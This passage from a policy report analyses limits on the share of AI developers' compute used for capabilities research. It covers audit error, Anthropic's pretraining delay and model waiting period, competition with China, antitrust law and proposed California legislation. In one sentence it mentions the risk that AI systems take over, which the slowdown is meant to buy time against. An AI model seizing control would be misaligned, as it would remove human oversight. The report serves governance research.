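| Models that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

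Dean and Larsen count serving that feeds into training as part of the capabilities share, which therefore falls from 66% to 20%. That is a cut of 70% in the compute behind capabilities research:

$$1 - \frac{20}{66} \approx 0.70$$

If the hypothetical company had a million H100e, the limit would cut its research compute from 660,000 H100e to 200,000. Its starting point resembles OpenAI's in 2024, since all research accounts for 73% of the company's chips in use and accounted for 74% of OpenAI's compute spending. A developer that started with 50% of its compute in research, roughly OpenAI's share in 2025, would lose 60% of its research compute under the same limit.

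Under Greenblatt's formula, a 70% cut in compute for experiments slows software progress by 42% if people do all the research, and by the full 70% if agents do all of it, because the cut then applies to the agents as well. Tadepalli concludes that the large role of research compute in Anthropic's acceleration is a reason to favour rules that restrict that compute.

A limit on the share still lets research grow with the company. If total capacity grows fourfold a year, research compute regains its old level after

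$$\frac{\ln(66/20)}{\ln 4} \approx 0.86\ \text{years}$$

or about ten months. At the world's recent growth rate of 2.6-fold a year, it takes 15 months. The limit therefore works mainly as a delay. In the version on the AI Futures Project's blog, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would postpone an intelligence explosion by a year. The formula above gives 13 months for a 15% cap and fourfold growth. That is weak support, because it considers nothing except the amount of compute.

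Larsen and Dean think a year would probably be too short to prevent AI systems from taking over, and they want governments to use the year to set up something more durable. They published quickly and say they are not very confident in any detail.

### How accurate an audit could be

Dean and Larsen consider the basic method too weak to verify a slowdown, since a company in a race would have strong reasons to get around it. They think auditors could limit the error to about 6% even under that pressure if additional measures were used, but nobody has built such a system.

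If the error means six percentage points of total compute, a company that reported 20% might use 26%. Its research compute would be 30% higher than reported, though still 61% lower than at the original 66%. The same error would matter more under a stricter limit, because a company that reported 10% might use 16%, or 60% more than reported.

Reports can be wrong because the records are false, because someone put jobs in the wrong category, or because work ran on chips missing from the records. The last two can happen without an outright lie, so Dean and Larsen want each report to state explicitly that the company does neither. Staff could also mislead their own leaders. The reply is that legal liability would give a chief executive and board good reason to check the figures themselves before signing.

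Physical measurements might help reveal the research share. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, could distinguish training from permitted work on a GPU by measuring the electric current it drew. But much research is inference, so detecting training would reveal only part of the research share. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a cryptographic proof that a particular model produced an answer. This could help an auditor check which models a company uses, but it would not show whether the answer was for a customer or an experiment.

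### Anthropic's delay and waiting period

Anthropic has slowed some of its own work without adopting a limit on its research share. On November 30, 2026, its chief executive announced in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), that the company would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of text. According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and no incident had prompted the decision. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research.

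*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimates of what such measures would achieve. The last row of the table comes from Larsen and Dean.

| Measure | Median delay | What it delays |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay in pretraining | 2–3 days | Dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for each new model | About 2 weeks | Full automation of AI research |
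| 14-day wait for each new model | About 4 weeks | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 60–90-day wait for each new model | About 2 months | Full automation of AI research |
| 60–90-day wait for each new model | 3.5–5 months | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 15% cap on capabilities research | About a year (rough estimate, no median given) | An intelligence explosion |

The pretraining delay has so little effect because the rest of the research continues. Researchers and agents keep improving algorithms and data for six weeks, and the postponed run then benefits from everything they found. What the company loses is mainly six weeks of help from the new model. Suppose, for illustration, that research runs at 1.7 times its unaided speed with the current model and would run at 1.8 times with the next one. Working at the lower speed for 42 days costs

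$$42 \times \left(1 - \frac{1.7}{1.8}\right) \approx 2.3\ \text{days}$$

of progress. Lifland thinks the model behind the 2–3 day estimate understates the delay a little. In his piece on disclosures, Lifland adds that postponing training runs lets unused software improvements pile up, which could cause a sudden jump in ability when training resumes.

A 14-day wait has a larger effect because it applies to every new model. Each generation starts helping with research two weeks late, which delays the next one. The estimates assume that the company follows the rule throughout the automation of research, but Anthropic has promised only an experiment. The ranges around the medians are also wide.

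Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. This is compatible with the AI Futures Project's estimate, because a company that releases a model six weeks late can lose customers even if the date when dangerous capabilities arrive hardly changes.

One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining some models and planned to spend the time on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an insider would probably expose a fake pause. Fortnightly compute reports would be better evidence because they would show whether the capabilities share had fallen between November and January.

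### A fixed cap or a conditional limit

*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) concludes that caps on research compute are about as good as waiting periods, or slightly better, and recommends using both. A cap slows research immediately, while a waiting period has more effect later, when each new model contributes more to building the next.

Other proposals would apply limits only under certain conditions. Amodei favours blocking the training or use of models that reach certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety, while IFP would redirect resources only after automated research crossed a risk threshold. A conditional rule avoids slowing research that turns out to be safe, but somebody has to judge the risk, and Lifland expects those judgments to be contested because the science of risk assessment is immature. A cap on the percentage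 of chip-hours is easier to measure, but it limits harmless and dangerous capabilities research equally.

Enforcing even a rule that doesn't mention compute shares requires much of the same information. To confirm that a company is waiting the required time before using a new model for research, an auditor has to know that none of the company's chips are running the model for that purpose.

### Where safety research ends

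Much safety research also makes models more useful. Getting a model to follow instructions reliably, for example, makes it both safer and easier to sell. Dean and Larsen admit that they have no crisp definition of capabilities research. They would include any work that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety, and they consider the exact boundary unimportant as long as the work it excludes can't advance capabilities much.

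This makes the label harder to abuse, but mixed projects would compete for the same 20% as pure capabilities research, and a company might drop them first because they contribute less to its next model. The company could also stretch the definition of safety to protect projects it wanted to keep. An auditor could catch obvious cases from the random project descriptions but would have to use judgment on borderline ones. The accounting problems described earlier, such as free use and reinforcement learning, would cause further disagreement.

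### Rivals and competition law

A developer that cuts its research alone may fall behind one that doesn't. Larsen and Dean reply that verified reports would let competitors trust a company's claim to have slowed down, so they could safely do the same. This would help companies that want to slow down together, but it would not restrain a company that wants to win.

China raises the same problem between countries. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, which increasingly gives it more AI researchers and experiments. Epoch AI's figures for where chips end up imply a ratio closer to seven. If American companies used 20% of their country's compute for capabilities research and Chinese companies used 66% of theirs, the American companies would still be using 2.1 to 2.7 times as much compute for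 that research.

National totals can mislead, though. If four American developers split the larger of those totals equally and China pooled all of its research compute, each American developer would have about two-thirds as much as the Chinese project. Parrack discusses this objection and the possibility that export controls fail. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, so it would probably need an international agreement.

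Developers that agreed to limit research could breach competition law, even if they did so for safety. A company can avoid this by publishing and reducing the share of its own computing capacity used for research without any agreement. Governments can also make an agreement unnecessary by setting the same limit for every large developer. A company that offers to cut its share only if its rivals do the same would need legal advice or official permission. Frequent public reports might also raise a milder competition concern, because they would make it easier for competitors to match each other's decisions.

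### Customer revenue

Moving compute to customers could defeat the purpose of the limit if the extra revenue buys more chips for research. In the example, the total compute used to serve customers rises about 2.5-fold. But research compute would return to its old level only once the company's total capacity had grown 3.3-fold, which fast-growing developers expect within a year even without the extra revenue. If that revenue raised growth from fourfold to fivefold a year, research compute would recover in about nine months instead of ten. The extra revenue is therefore a reason to lower the cap over time, but only a modest reason to doubt the cap's initial effect.

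The same revenue makes a cap easier for a company to accept than a complete pause, which would leave it paying for chips it had little use for. But the new capacity might sell for much less than the old, especially if there is a glut of agents.

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, questions whether compute for safety research should come from capabilities research. In Gan's economic model, a regulator can instead take compute used to serve customers. Doing this early lowers a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed to 51%, and a 25% chance to 14%. These results are within one percentage point of the best rule tested that also cuts capabilities research. However, the regulator can delay each capability only up to a deadline, which limits how much a slowdown could achieve, and the probabilities depend on assumptions about how much safety research helps.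 Larsen and Dean want the delay itself, because they expect governments to need the time.

### Who could require and check the reports

A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog argues that no existing American statute explicitly mentions compute allocation. Regulators could still use general powers to seek the figures. The FTC could demand them, though its study of cloud partnerships took a year and left much of the detail secret. The SEC could press a developer that sells shares to the public for figures that matter to investors.

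California's SB 53 already requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks. Dean and Larsen suggest adding compute shares to those frameworks at first, then moving them as soon as possible to financial filings or another channel with real penalties for false reports.

Outside assessors have started to get the access they would need to audit these shares. Amodei writes that Anthropic now works with embedded evaluators, who have roughly the same access as employees, and he wants the law to require them at all frontier developers. But access alone doesn't guarantee an audit; Anthropic, for example, decided to drop the shares from METR's assessment.

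Two bills introduced in California on December 7, 2026 would go further. AB 1 would strengthen SB 53 and add embedded evaluators, according to Mowshowitz's *RTFB* (2026). From April 2027, SB 27 would cap the share of compute that the largest developers use for frontier research and impose a waiting period on new models. The bill does not yet specify the percentage or the length of the wait. Developers would also publish monthly reports on how they divide compute among risk mitigation, research and serving, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*.

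In *Analyzing SB 27*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who have advised one of the bill's sponsors, support the bill but consider its verification too weak and slow. Independent checks of the reports would become compulsory only in October 2028, 18 months after the cap began and well after these forecasters expect AI to match the best human researchers. Each developer could also choose how to measure compute, which would make the reported shares hard to compare.

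Federal law might override the state's rules before then. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* describes a draft federal act that would block state laws on AI model development for three years. Nobody had introduced the act in Congress by early December 2026.
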